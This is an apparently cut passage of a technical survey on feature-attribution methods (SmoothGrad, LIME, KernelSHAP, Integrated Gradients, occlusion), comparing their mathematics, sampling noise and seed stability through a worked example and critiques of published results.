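The factor of $d$ reflects a real difference between the methods, because one gradient consists of $d$ slopes, whereas one run of the model returns a single number. If the model is linear, the first gradient is the exact answer, but C-LIME needs $d + 1$ outputs before its regression has a unique solution. For a 224 × 224-pixel colour image, that means 150,529 runs.

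### The noise in the running example

The gradient of $x_1^2 \, x_2$ has no upper limit, so the SmoothGrad bound doesn't cover it, but a direct calculation gives the noise. These are the standard errors of the two scores at $(2, 3)$ with 100 copies (for C-LIME, the large-sample approximation):

| | Expected scores | SmoothGrad | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 1$ | $(12, \; 5)$ | $(0.75, \; 0.42)$ | $(1.22, \; 0.85)$ |
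| $\sigma = 0.1$ | $(12, \; 4.01)$ | $(0.07, \; 0.04)$ | $(0.12, \; 0.08)$ |

At $\sigma = 1$, C-LIME needs about 2.6 times as many copies as SmoothGrad to estimate the first score equally well, and four times as many for the second. Both methods get more precise as $\sigma$ shrinks, because a smooth function is closer to linear in a smaller neighbourhood.

### The experiment on three datasets

Agarwal and colleagues tested the equivalence on one simulated dataset and two from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets:

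- The simulated data has 1,000 points with two features. The two classes are Gaussian clusters centred at $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$.
- Bankruptcy has 10,503 Polish companies. The model predicts from 15 features, such as net profit and inventory, whether a company will go bankrupt.
- Online Shopping has 12,330 visits to a shop's website. The model predicts from 11 features, such as the number of pages visited, whether the visitor will buy something.

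They dropped all categorical features, since C-LIME needs continuous ones, and rescaled the rest to mean 0 and variance 1 in the two real datasets. For each dataset they trained a two-layer network with 10 ELU units per layer on 80% of the data. The reported test accuracies are 99.5%, 96.3% and 99.8%. The first figure can't be right for the data as described, because clusters with unit variance at those centres overlap so much that even the best possible classifier averages only 92%. This matters little here, since the equivalence should hold for any such network, whatever its accuracy.

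For every test point, they computed both explanations with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and summed the absolute differences between the scores (the L1 distance). They then averaged this distance over the test set. The average fell on all three datasets as the number of copies grew, and they judged that the methods agreed once there were about 100 copies, far fewer than their bounds require.

The experiment provides little evidence about larger inputs, because none of the models has more than 15 features and the factor of $d$ therefore has little effect. The L1 distance is also absolute. If a network is very confident, its output is nearly flat, so both explanations are close to zero and the distance between them is small however noisy they are. This might partly explain why, on Bankruptcy, a network stopped early in training, at 86% accuracy, needed more copies before the two methods agreed than the fully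 trained one did. The paper offers no explanation for this difference.

Theory and experiment disagree about the effect of a small $\sigma$. When $\epsilon$ is small and $\|x\|$ is at least 1, lowering $\sigma^2$ from 1 to 0.01 raises the C-LIME bound by a factor of a million. In the experiment, the same change made the methods agree sooner, as the calculation for the running example would suggest. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that their worst-case analysis causes the mismatch, and two details support this. First, their proof fits the linear model without an intercept, which makes the bound depend on $\|x\|$. With an intercept, moving the origin of the features would change nothing. Second, the theorem allows any bounded model, including one with a jump. For the step function of the previous section, explained at the jump, the standard error of C-LIME with 100 copies does grow, from 0.03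 at $\sigma = 1$ to 0.3 at $\sigma = 0.1$. But keeping the same precision would take only 100 times as many copies, so most of the factor of a million comes from the looseness of the proof.

### Why LIME changes with the random seed

Standard LIME uses random masks, so its explanations can also vary between runs. Tan and colleagues ran it twice on the same image with 16,384 masks each time, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the random draws). The two sets of most important segments had a Jaccard index below 0.4, where the index is the number of segments in both sets divided by the number in either.

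They trace this to the distance weights. In their version of LIME, a mask that removes $r$ segments gets the weight

$$\pi(z) = e^{-r/\sigma^2}.$$

With a kernel width of $\sigma = 0.25$, each removed segment divides a mask's weight by $e^{16}$, or about nine million. A typical mask over 20 segments removes ten of them, so its weight is about $10^{-70}$. Only one mask in 50,000 removes fewer than two segments.

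LIME's software also adds a ridge penalty with $\lambda = 1$. When every weight is tiny, the penalty dominates the squared errors and the fitted scores are close to zero:

$$w \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \pi(z_k) \, f(x_{z_k}) \, z_k.$$

Almost all of this sum comes from the masks that removed the fewest segments. If a single mask removed only three segments, those three get scores near zero and the other 17 get nearly identical scores. Changing the seed changes which three segments score near zero.

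Across 100 ImageNet photographs and ten seeds, the Jaccard index for the top 20 segments was still about 0.4 with more than 2,000 masks, which means roughly 11 of the 20 segments were shared. If an image has 40 segments, two random choices of 20 would share ten on average.

Removing the penalty alone helped only a little, because the weights are so small that the regression has hardly any usable data and its solution is unstable even without the penalty. Removing the weights helped much more.

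### Moving the weights into the sampling

The repair that Tan and colleagues propose, GLIME-Binomial, draws masks in proportion to their weights and then counts them all equally. The weight $e^{-r/\sigma^2}$ is a product with one factor per segment: 1 if the mask keeps it and $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$ if not. Drawing from the weighted distribution therefore means tossing a separate biased coin for each segment and keeping it with probability

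$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}.$$

Every mask now has weight 1, so the squared errors outweigh the penalty after a modest number of masks. Both versions approach the same explanation as the number of masks grows. Tan and colleagues report that GLIME-Binomial gives stable explanations with 200 to 400 masks.

They also prove that a number of masks of order $\epsilon^{-2} d^5 e^{4/\sigma^2} \ln(d/\delta)$ is sufficient for it, and that LIME's corresponding bound is exponentially larger in $d$. Neither bound is shown to be necessary, so the comparison doesn't prove that LIME needs exponentially more masks. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the factor $e^{4/\sigma^2}$ alone is about $6 \times 10^{27}$, which makes both bounds useless for choosing a sample size.

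At $\sigma = 0.25$, the formula for $p$ implies that a segment is removed about once in nine million draws, so nearly every "masked" copy is the untouched image. Explanations based on identical copies will agree whether or not they are informative, so the results at larger widths are a fairer test. With 128 masks, Tan and colleagues measured a Jaccard index of 0.95 at $\sigma = 0.25$, but only 0.60 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.53 at $\sigma = 1$. With 1,024 masks, the last two rose to 0.77 and 0.73. These values still improve on LIME's at the same widths, but by much less than at $\sigma = 0.25$.

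The extreme weights also depend on a setting. Tan and colleagues set the distance to Euclidean, while the LIME package uses cosine distance for images by default, as Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe. The default weight for a mask that removes a fraction $t$ of the segments is

$$\exp\!\left( -\frac{(1 - \sqrt{1 - t})^2}{2 \cdot 0.25^2} \right),$$

which is about 0.5 for a half-masked image. With the default 1,000 masks and around 100 segments, Garreau and Mardaoui treat the penalty as negligible. A width of 0.25 is thus harmless with one distance and ruinous with the other. The documentation of an explanation library by deel-ai, which uses Euclidean distance by default, sets the width to 45 and warns that a width unsuited to the input size sends all the weights close to zero.

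### Seed noise without extreme weights

LIME's results still vary between runs when the weights are fixed. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images, with the same segments and new random masks. The rankings of the ten segments with the largest average scores agreed well, with a mean Kendall's W of 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1, but these segments are the easiest to rank consistently.

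Results for scanned documents vary more. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained a ResNet-50 classifier of invoices, budgets and forms, and measured the rank correlation between repeated runs. The correlation was 0.43 with segments from Quickshift, LIME's default segmentation algorithm for images, and 0.98 with a plain 4 × 4 grid. They used no penalty, so the penalty cannot explain the low value.

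The number of segments is a more likely cause. When Telnoff and colleagues combined boxes around the text with a grid for the rest of the page, the correlation fell from 0.84 with a 4 × 4 grid to 0.62 with a 30 × 10 grid. With equal weights and $N$ masks that keep each segment half the time, each score has a standard error of roughly $2s/\sqrt{N}$, where $s$ is the typical error of the linear fit. For $s = 0.1$ and 1,000 masks, this is 0.006. Using smaller segments doesn't raise the standard error much as long as $N$ is far larger than the number of segments, but it does make each segment's effect smaller. The ranking of effects below 0.006 is mostly chance.

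KernelSHAP has no penalty and its weights don't vanish, but it also fits a regression to a random sample of masks. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on sampling for KernelSHAP, notes that if the model has no interactions between features, the estimates are exact as soon as the sampled masks determine a unique fit. KernelSHAP's sampling noise therefore comes from interactions, just as C-LIME's comes from curvature. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that with $d$ features, on the order of $d \ln^4 d$ masks are enough for KernelSHAP's error to follow the usual large-sample formula. For LeverageSHAP, which favours masks with more influence on the fit, on the order of $d \ln^2 d$ are enough. With 100 features, these orders are about 45,000 and 2,100, each multiplied by an unknown constant.

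A user can also estimate the noise from the run itself. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) keeps sampling until the largest standard error is small compared with the spread of the scores. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) never draws the same mask twice, so the error reaches zero once the sample contains every mask. It estimates the remaining error by resampling. Standard errors don't measure bias, however. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) notes that regression estimates of Shapley values have some bias, and that attempts to remove it have generally increased the variance a lot.

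### Separating seed noise from input changes

Researchers often use one word for both kinds of instability. *ABLE* (2025), for example, defines stability as robustness to minor input noise or a change of seed. Taking more samples reduces seed noise, but it doesn't help if the expected explanation changes sharply with the input. Confusing the two can also distort results. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) warns that an earlier study of LIME under small changes to a text may have underestimated its stability, because LIME's sampling varies even when the text doesn't change.

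Explanations of two inputs can differ because of the seed alone, so it helps to fix the seed or measure the seed noise before attributing the difference to the inputs. In the running example, moving from $(2, 3)$ to $(2.1, 3)$ with $\sigma = 1$ changes the expected SmoothGrad explanation by $(0.6, \; 0.41)$. If each explanation uses its own 100 random copies, the standard errors of the measured change are $(1.07, \; 0.61)$, which are larger than the change itself. If both use the same 100 noise vectors, the standard errors drop to $(0.02, \; 0.02)$.

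For LIME on images, the segments must also stay fixed, because a small change to the image can alter the segmentation, and the same seed then produces masks that cover different parts of the image.

Fixing the random seed makes an explanation repeatable but doesn't make it accurate. Someone who shows a single explanation to a loan applicant, for example, should still run the method on the same input with several seeds and not rely on any ranking that changes with the seed.

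## How masking features relates to integrating gradients

Stein's lemma does not apply to masks, but the Shapley value, which uses masks, is still related to Integrated Gradients. Both integrate a gradient along the diagonal of a cube and differ only in which function's gradient they use.

### The multilinear extension

The $2^d$ masks are the corners of a $d$-dimensional cube, and the masked output $v(S)$ assigns a number to each corner. In 1972 the game theorist Guillermo Owen extended such corner values to the whole cube. For a point $z$ whose entries lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the multilinear extension is

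$$F(z) = \sum_{S} v(S) \prod_{i \in S} z_i \prod_{i \notin S} (1 - z_i).$$

This is the model's average output if we keep each feature $i$ with probability $z_i$, independently of the others. $F$ is a straight line in each $z_i$ while the other entries stay fixed, so its slope in that direction is the difference between keeping feature $i$ for certain and removing it for certain:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}(z) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr],$$

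where $S$ is the random set of other features that we kept. On the diagonal, where every entry of $z$ equals $t$, a particular set $S$ comes up with probability $t^{|S|} (1 - t)^{d - |S| - 1}$. Integrating this probability over $t$ gives

$$\int_0^1 t^{|S|} (1 - t)^{d - |S| - 1} \, dt = \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!},$$

which is the weight of $S$ in the formula for the Shapley value. Therefore

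$$\phi_i^{\text{Shapley}} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}(t, \dots, t) \, dt.$$

We can also see this without the integral. If every feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, all orders of arrival are equally likely. When a feature arrives at time $t$, each of the others has already arrived with probability $t$.

### The same integral for the model itself

The model also defines a function on the cube:

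$$g(z) = f\bigl( x' + z \odot (x - x') \bigr).$$

$g$ and $F$ are equal at the corners of the cube, because both give the output for a masked input, but they can differ inside it. For example, if the input is a photograph, the baseline is black and every $z_i$ is 0.5, then $F$ is the average output over images in which a random half of the pixels are black, whereas $g$ is the output for one image at half brightness.

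By the chain rule, $\partial g / \partial z_i = (x_i - x_i') \, \partial f / \partial x_i$, so Integrated Gradients is

$$\phi_i^{\text{IG}} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i}(t, \dots, t) \, dt.$$

Economists call this the Aumann–Shapley method and use it to divide a joint cost among the people who caused it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) compared it with the Shapley value six years before Sundararajan and two other colleagues introduced Integrated Gradients.

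In the running example, only the mask that keeps both features has a nonzero output, so $F(z) = 12 z_1 z_2$. The model itself gives $g(z) = (2 z_1)^2 (3 z_2) = 12 z_1^2 z_2$. The two attributions are

$$\text{Shapley:} \; \left( \int_0^1 12t \, dt, \; \int_0^1 12t \, dt \right) = (6, 6), \qquad \text{IG:} \; \left( \int_0^1 24t^2 \, dt, \; \int_0^1 12t^2 \, dt \right) = (8, 4).$$

Both methods' attributions add up to 12. The Shapley value splits this total equally because removing either feature makes the output zero. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ twice as much as $x_2$ because the output depends on the square of $x_1$. For $2 x_1 x_2$, which has the same masked outputs, both methods return $(6, 6)$, so only the Integrated Gradients attributions differ between the two models.

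A drawback of this sensitivity is that Integrated Gradients can depend on how a feature is recorded. Suppose the dataset records $u = x_1^2$ instead of $x_1$, as when an engineer stores a signal's power rather than its amplitude. The model becomes $u \, x_2$ and makes the same predictions, but Integrated Gradients changes from $(8, 4)$ to $(6, 6)$. The Shapley value is $(6, 6)$ in both cases.

### From edges to the diagonal

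The Shapley value is also an average of integrals of the model's own gradient along different paths. Each order of adding features is a path along the edges of the cube. If $x_1$ goes first, it rises from 0 to 2 while $x_2$ is still 0, so the output doesn't change. Then $x_2$ rises from 0 to 3 and the output rises by 12. That path gives $(0, 12)$. Adding $x_2$ first gives $(12, 0)$, so the average is $(6, 6)$.

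Sun and Sundararajan observe that the average moves towards the diagonal result if one divides the cube into a finer grid. To see this in the example, cut each feature's rise into $n$ equal steps and put all $2n$ steps in random order. The average attribution is then

$$\left( 8 - \frac{2}{n}, \; 4 + \frac{2}{n} \right).$$

One step per feature gives the Shapley value, two steps give $(7, 5)$, and ten give $(7.8, 4.2)$. In this sense, Integrated Gradients is the Shapley value of a game in which features are added in small steps.

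### When the two agree

If the model is multilinear between baseline and input, then $g = F$ and the two methods agree. A multilinear model can contain products of different features, but no powers or other nonlinear functions of a single feature. The methods also agree for an additive model $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, even if the $f_i$ are nonlinear, and both assign feature $i$ the value $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x_i')$.

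Sun and Sundararajan proved that sums of these two types are the only functions for which the methods agree for every baseline and input. For $x_1^2 x_2^2$, both methods split the output equally when the baseline is zero. But for the input $(2, 1)$ and the baseline $(1, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives about $(1.17, 2.83)$ and the Shapley value is $(1.5, 2.5)$.

They illustrate the multilinear case with a firm whose spending is the product of the amount it buys, the foreign price and the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Multiplying each variable's change by the slope of spending with respect to that variable at the final values gives $(18, 82.5, 30)$, which adds up to 130.5. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both give about $(8.6, 62.3, 15.1)$, which adds up to 86.

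For functions of this class, they also show that only one method satisfies a short list of axioms:

- A variable that has no effect scores zero.
- The scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores.
- Relabelling the variables doesn't matter.
- Increasing a variable that can only raise the output never gives it a negative score.
- Changing a variable's unit or zero point doesn't matter.

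Outside this class, the two methods give different attributions, though both satisfy all the listed axioms. The axioms don't determine whether $(6, 6)$ or $(8, 4)$ is the right attribution for $x_1^2 x_2$, so a user has to decide whether the values between baseline and input should count.

### What LIME computes with many masks

With unlimited masks, equal weights and no penalty, Garreau and Mardaoui show that LIME's weight for segment $j$ is

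$$w_j = 2 \, \bigl( \mathbb{E}[f(x_z) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_z)] \bigr).$$

In the running example, the average output is 6 over the masks that keep $x_1$ and 3 over all four masks. The weight for $x_1$ is therefore $2 \cdot (6 - 3) = 6$. The weight for $x_2$ is the same, so LIME gives $(6, 6)$.

This weight is the slope of $F$ at the centre of the cube, where every $z_i$ is one half. The Shapley value averages the slope over the whole diagonal. If features interact only in pairs, the slope changes linearly along the diagonal, so its average equals its value at the midpoint and the two methods agree. With interactions among three or more features, they generally differ.

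Garreau and Mardaoui analyse a simple case of such interactions, a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape covers $p$ segments and masking turns them black, LIME with equal weights gives each segment $1/2^{p-1}$, while the Shapley value gives each $1/p$. For ten segments, these scores are about 0.002 and 0.1. LIME still ranks the right segments first, but its scores add up to only about 2% of the output. Each additional segment the shape covers halves LIME's scores, even if the overlap is very small.

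### LIME and Integrated Gradients on images

For a linear model, LIME's weight for a segment exactly equals the sum of Integrated Gradients over the segment's pixels. If $f(x) = \sum_u \lambda_u x_u$ over pixels $u$, both are the sum of $\lambda_u (x_u - x_u')$ over the segment, whatever LIME's kernel width.

For a nonlinear network, Garreau and Mardaoui replace the model with a linear one whose slopes are the average gradients between the image and its replacement. LIME's weights for this linear model are again sums of Integrated Gradients. Garreau and Mardaoui don't prove that the linear model is accurate, so they test it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 larger photographs, comparing the five segments with the highest LIME weights to the five with the highest summed Integrated Gradients.

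On CIFAR-10, the Jaccard index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. On the larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3. An index of 0.35 means the lists shared two or three of their five segments on a typical image. Random choice would give about 0.05, so the overlap is well above chance, but it is weakest for the large networks that people most want to explain. Even where the lists overlapped, the scores differed considerably.

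The comparison also requires a smooth model. For a random forest, Integrated Gradients are all zero, while LIME's weights usually aren't. For a network close to linear, the connection could save time, because Integrated Gradients used 20 gradients per image, while LIME needed 1,000 runs of the model.

### Occlusion and Gradient × Input as slopes

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, rewrite occlusion with a zero baseline as an integral too:

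$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_1, \dots, \alpha x_i, \dots, x_d) \, d\alpha.$$

Gradient × Input, Occlusion and Integrated Gradients each score feature $i$ by multiplying its value by a slope. Gradient × Input uses the slope at the input. Occlusion uses the average slope as feature $i$ alone shrinks to zero, and Integrated Gradients uses the average slope as all features shrink to zero together. For $x_1 = 2$ in the running example, the slopes are 12, 6 and 4 respectively, so the scores are 24, 12 and 8.

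To compare the methods, Ancona and colleagues define a property called Sensitivity-$n$. A method has it if setting any $n$ features to zero lowers the output by the sum of their scores. Occlusion satisfies it for $n = 1$ by definition, and Integrated Gradients satisfies it when $n$ is the total number of features. They prove that occlusion, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and two layer-by-layer methods all satisfy it for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly. In that case, all five give the same scores.

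The result covers all five methods together, but some of them agree under weaker conditions. For $x_1^2 + x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, occlusion and Integrated Gradients both give $(4, 3)$ and have the property for every $n$, while Gradient × Input gives $(8, 3)$ and does not.

Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients can also agree on a nonlinear model. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the output, so the gradient is the same along the line from a zero baseline to the input. One such network computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$. At $(2, 1)$, both gradient methods give $(2, 0)$, while occlusion gives $(1, 0)$ and Shapley values are $(1.5, 0.5)$. Most real networks have bias terms, which can make the two gradient methods disagree.

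Ancona and colleagues also measured how closely each method satisfies Sensitivity-$n$. They removed random sets of features and computed the correlation between the summed scores and the drop in output. Occlusion did best for single features, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. They recommend Integrated Gradients for effects that involve many features. With a shallow network for film reviews, all methods gave nearly the same scores because each word contributed almost independently of the others.

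A test on a handwritten zero shows the same trade-off. Deleting the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, deleting in the order given by Integrated Gradients had the larger effect.

### Dividing up the Taylor terms

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) compares methods by how they divide the terms of a Taylor series. The paper expands the model at the baseline, so each term is a constant times a product of powers of $x_i - x_i'$. The running example has one term, $x_1^2 x_2$, which has degree 2 in $x_1$ and degree 1 in $x_2$, and equals 12 at the input.

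The table shows what each method gives to a feature in a term that involves $s$ features, where $k_i$ is the feature's degree and $k$ is the total degree. LIME is not among the fourteen methods, so its row is derived from the slope of $F$ at the centre.

| Method | Slope on the cube | Share of the term | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | of $F$ at $(1, \dots, 1)$ | $1$ | $(12, 12)$ |
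| LIME, equal weights | of $F$ at the centre | $1/2^{s-1}$ | $(6, 6)$ |
| Shapley value | of $F$, averaged over the diagonal | $1/s$ | $(6, 6)$ |
| Gradient × Input, zero baseline | of $g$ at $(1, \dots, 1)$ | $k_i$ | $(24, 12)$ |
| Integrated Gradients | of $g$, averaged over the diagonal | $k_i / k$ | $(8, 4)$ |

The row for Gradient × Input differs from Deng and colleagues' account, in which the method keeps only the first-order term. Their account holds for an expansion at the input. If it also held for an expansion at the baseline, the method would return $(0, 0)$ in the running example, because the first-order terms there are zero. Differentiating a term of the baseline expansion shows that the method multiplies it by the feature's degree in that term.

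Deng and colleagues also prove that the Taylor terms involving exactly the features in a set $S$ add up to a quantity that depends only on masked outputs:

$$H(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|} \, v(T).$$

Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend. For the two features of the running example together, it is $12 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 12$. Masking methods depend only on these totals, so their rules in the table hold for any model, but the rules for the two gradient methods hold only for smooth models.

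To judge the methods, they propose that each term should be divided among the features in it, with nothing left over or counted twice. Occlusion breaks this rule by giving the whole term to every feature in it. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both follow the rule, so it can't be used to choose between them either.

They tested the formulas for seven of the methods on a quadratic model and a small sigmoid network, both trained on handwritten digits. The predicted scores were within 0.2% of the actual ones for the quadratic model and within 2.7% for the network. But the test was limited, because they kept only first- and second-order terms and created each baseline by adding noise to the input. The higher-order terms they dropped would probably matter more with a distant baseline, such as a black image.

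Combining masks with gradient paths doesn't always keep the advantages of both. *GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) proposes such a combination and shows that, for multilinear models, it credits an interaction among $s$ features with only $1/s$ of its value. For example, $2 x_1 x_2$ equals 12 at $(2, 3)$, but the method explains only half of that.

### How far methods are from Gradient × Input

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that many methods must give results similar to Gradient × Input. They consider any method that is linear in the model, gives zero to features without any effect, and has scores that add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. For a twice-differentiable model and any point $x_0$, such a method satisfies

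$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \phi(x, R),$$

where $R$ is the model minus its tangent plane at $x_0$. If $x_0$ is the input and the baseline is zero, the first term is Gradient × Input. The proof explains the tangent plane and the rest separately, which linearity allows. The other two properties then leave only one possible explanation of a plane.

The equation holds no matter how poorly Gradient × Input approximates the attribution, because the remainder $\phi(x, R)$ includes whatever error the approximation makes. In the running example, Gradient × Input is $(24, 12)$, so the remainder is $(-18, -6)$ for the Shapley value and $(-16, -8)$ for Integrated Gradients. Each remainder, as a vector, is at least twice as long as the corresponding attribution.

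To limit the remainder, Taimeskhanov and Garreau add the assumption that the method is Lipschitz in the model: if two models differ by at most $\epsilon$ everywhere, their scores differ by at most $L \epsilon$. With all features between 0 and 1, the remainder's length is then at most

$$\frac{L \, d \, M}{2},$$

where $M$ is the model's greatest curvature, measured by the norm of its matrix of second derivatives. For the Shapley value of the running example, rescaled to the unit square, $L = 2$ and $M \approx 38.8$. The bound is about 78. The actual remainder has length 19 and the attribution 8.5.

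Integrated Gradients does not satisfy the extra assumption, so the bound doesn't apply to it, though the equation still does. For example, adding $0.001 \sin\bigl(10^6 (z_1 - z_2)\bigr)$ to $g$ changes the output by at most 0.001, but it changes the Integrated Gradients at $(1, 1)$ by $(1000, -1000)$.

ReLU networks are also a problem, because their slope jumps at the corners between linear pieces. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest smoothing the network slightly and then reducing the smoothing to zero. But as the smoothing decreases, the curvature at the corners grows without limit, and so does the bound.

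The size of the remainder depends on the network. It must have been close to zero for the shallow film-review network, where all the methods agreed. For InceptionV3, Garreau and Mardaoui plotted the prediction along the line from an image to its replacement and found that the curve can be almost flat near the image when the network is confident. Gradient × Input is then close to zero, and the remainder makes up nearly the whole attribution. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. This evidence is indirect, and some of the six methods may lack the three properties, but correlations that low make it unlikely that most methods are close to Gradient × Input on ordinary models.

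## One fitting problem behind eight methods

Han and colleagues place eight explanation methods in one framework, which they call local function approximation. Each method fits a simple model to the black-box model on changed copies of the input. The methods differ in which copies they use and how they measure the error of the fit.

A user of the framework chooses a class $\mathcal{H}$ of simple models, a neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$ and a loss $\ell$. The explanation is the simple model with the lowest average loss:

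$$h^* = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \bigl[ \ell(f, h, x, \xi) \bigr].$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change. Some methods add it to the input as noise, and others multiply the input by it as a mask, which amounts to a baseline of zero. In both cases, $x_\xi$ is the changed input. All eight methods fit a linear model $h(\xi) = w \cdot \xi$ without an intercept, and the weights $w$ are the attribution.

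### Matching outputs or matching slopes

The framework uses two losses. Squared error compares outputs, and gradient matching compares slopes:

$$\bigl( f(x_\xi) - h(\xi) \bigr)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bigl\| \nabla_\xi f(x_\xi) - \nabla_\xi h(\xi) \bigr\|^2.$$

Gradient matching cannot determine an intercept, because two functions with the same gradients can still differ by a constant. This does not affect the attribution, which consists only of the weights.

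SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise and matches gradients. The gradient of a linear model is $w$ everywhere, so the average loss is $\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(x + \xi) - w\|^2$. Setting its derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$-2 \, \mathbb{E}\bigl[ \nabla f(x + \xi) - w \bigr] = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x + \xi)].$$

This follows because the mean minimises the average squared distance. It also holds for any finite set of noisy copies. C-LIME applies squared error to the same copies, but it reaches the same weights only as the number of copies goes to infinity, and that result depends on Stein's lemma.

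For Integrated Gradients, every entry of the mask has the same value $t$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the copies lie on the line from zero to the input. The slope of the output with respect to mask entry $i$ is $x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i (tx)$. The best weight is again the mean slope, here over $t$, which equals Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline.

The derivation needs one shared $t$ but a separate derivative for each entry. Han and colleagues describe $\xi$ inconsistently, as a single random number in their summary table and as a vector in their proof. If $\xi$ is a single number, there is only one slope to match, so any two weights that add up to 12 fit the running example equally well. If $\xi$ is a vector of independent entries, the average runs over the whole square instead of its diagonal and gives $(6, 4)$, which differs from the Integrated Gradients result and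 doesn't add up to 12.

### Eight results for the running example

The table gives the neighbourhood, loss and resulting attribution for $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 \, x_2$ at $(2, 3)$.

| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gaussian noise, $\sigma \to 0$ | gradient matching | $(12, 4)$ |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 1$ | gradient matching | $(12, 5)$ |
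| C-LIME | Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 1$ | squared error | $(12, 5)$ |
| Gradient × Input | the last stretch of the line from zero to the input, shrinking to the input | gradient matching | $(24, 12)$ |
| Integrated Gradients | the whole line from zero to the input | gradient matching | $(8, 4)$ |
| LIME | random masks, here with equal weights | squared error | $(4, 4)$ |
| KernelSHAP | random masks with Shapley weights | squared error | $(6, 6)$ |
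| Occlusion | one feature removed at a time | squared error on the drop in output | $(12, 12)$ |

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad differ only in the width of the noise, and SmoothGrad and C-LIME only in the loss.

The plain gradient and Gradient × Input both measure the model's slope at the input. Their scores differ because the plain gradient measures slope per unit of the feature, while Gradient × Input measures it per unit of the mask, and one unit of the mask moves a feature from 0 to its full value of 2 or 3. Integrated Gradients also uses mask units, but its neighbourhood includes points near zero, where this function is flatter, so its scores are lower than those of Gradient × Input.

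LIME and KernelSHAP use the same four masked inputs with different weights. KernelSHAP puts infinite weight on the unmasked input, so its scores must add up to the output there, which is 12. LIME with equal weights does not have to match that output exactly. It predicts 8 there, which reduces its errors on the inputs with one feature removed. LIME's scores of $(4, 4)$ also depend on fitting without an intercept. With an intercept, as in LIME's usual software, the scores are $(6, 6)$.

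Occlusion fits the framework least naturally. The summary table lists its masks as "random one-hot vectors", but a mask with a single 1 would keep one feature and remove all the others. In the two-feature example, both scores would then be zero. The proof avoids this by fitting the drop in output when only the marked feature is removed. Each feature has one drop and one weight, so the fit is always perfect. But it never uses the input with both features removed, where the sum of the scores is wrong by 12.

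The framework can also generate new methods. Han and colleagues suggest a sparse SmoothGrad, which adds a penalty for every nonzero weight. For a linear $h$, this method has a closed-form solution, although they state that it has none. The solution keeps each SmoothGrad score whose square exceeds the penalty and sets the others to zero. With a penalty of 30, the attribution $(12, 5)$ becomes $(12, 0)$.

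### The no-free-lunch theorem

A linear model that imitates $f$ well in one neighbourhood may do badly in another. Han and colleagues state this as a theorem. Each simple model in $\mathcal{H}$ has a largest loss over all possible inputs, and $d(f, \mathcal{H})$ is the smallest of these largest losses. If an explanation $h^*$ has a loss of at most $\epsilon$ throughout one neighbourhood, there is a second neighbourhood in which its largest loss is at least $d(f, \mathcal{H})$.

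The proof takes the point in the whole input space where $h^*$ has its largest loss, and draws the second neighbourhood from the straight line between $x$ and that point. Every simple model has a largest loss of at least $d(f, \mathcal{H})$, so the loss of $h^*$ at that point is at least $d(f, \mathcal{H})$ too.

This result is weak. The proof never uses the first neighbourhood or $\epsilon$, so the conclusion holds for every linear model, regardless of how well it fits the first neighbourhood. The second neighbourhood may also be irrelevant to users. In the running example, the plane that C-LIME fits with $\sigma = 1$ predicts 366 at $(20, 30)$, where the true output is 12,000, but that point is 18 standard deviations from the explained input in $x_1$ and 27 in $x_2$. The theorem also doesn't show that another linear model would fit the second neighbourhood better, which a real trade-off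 between explanations would require.

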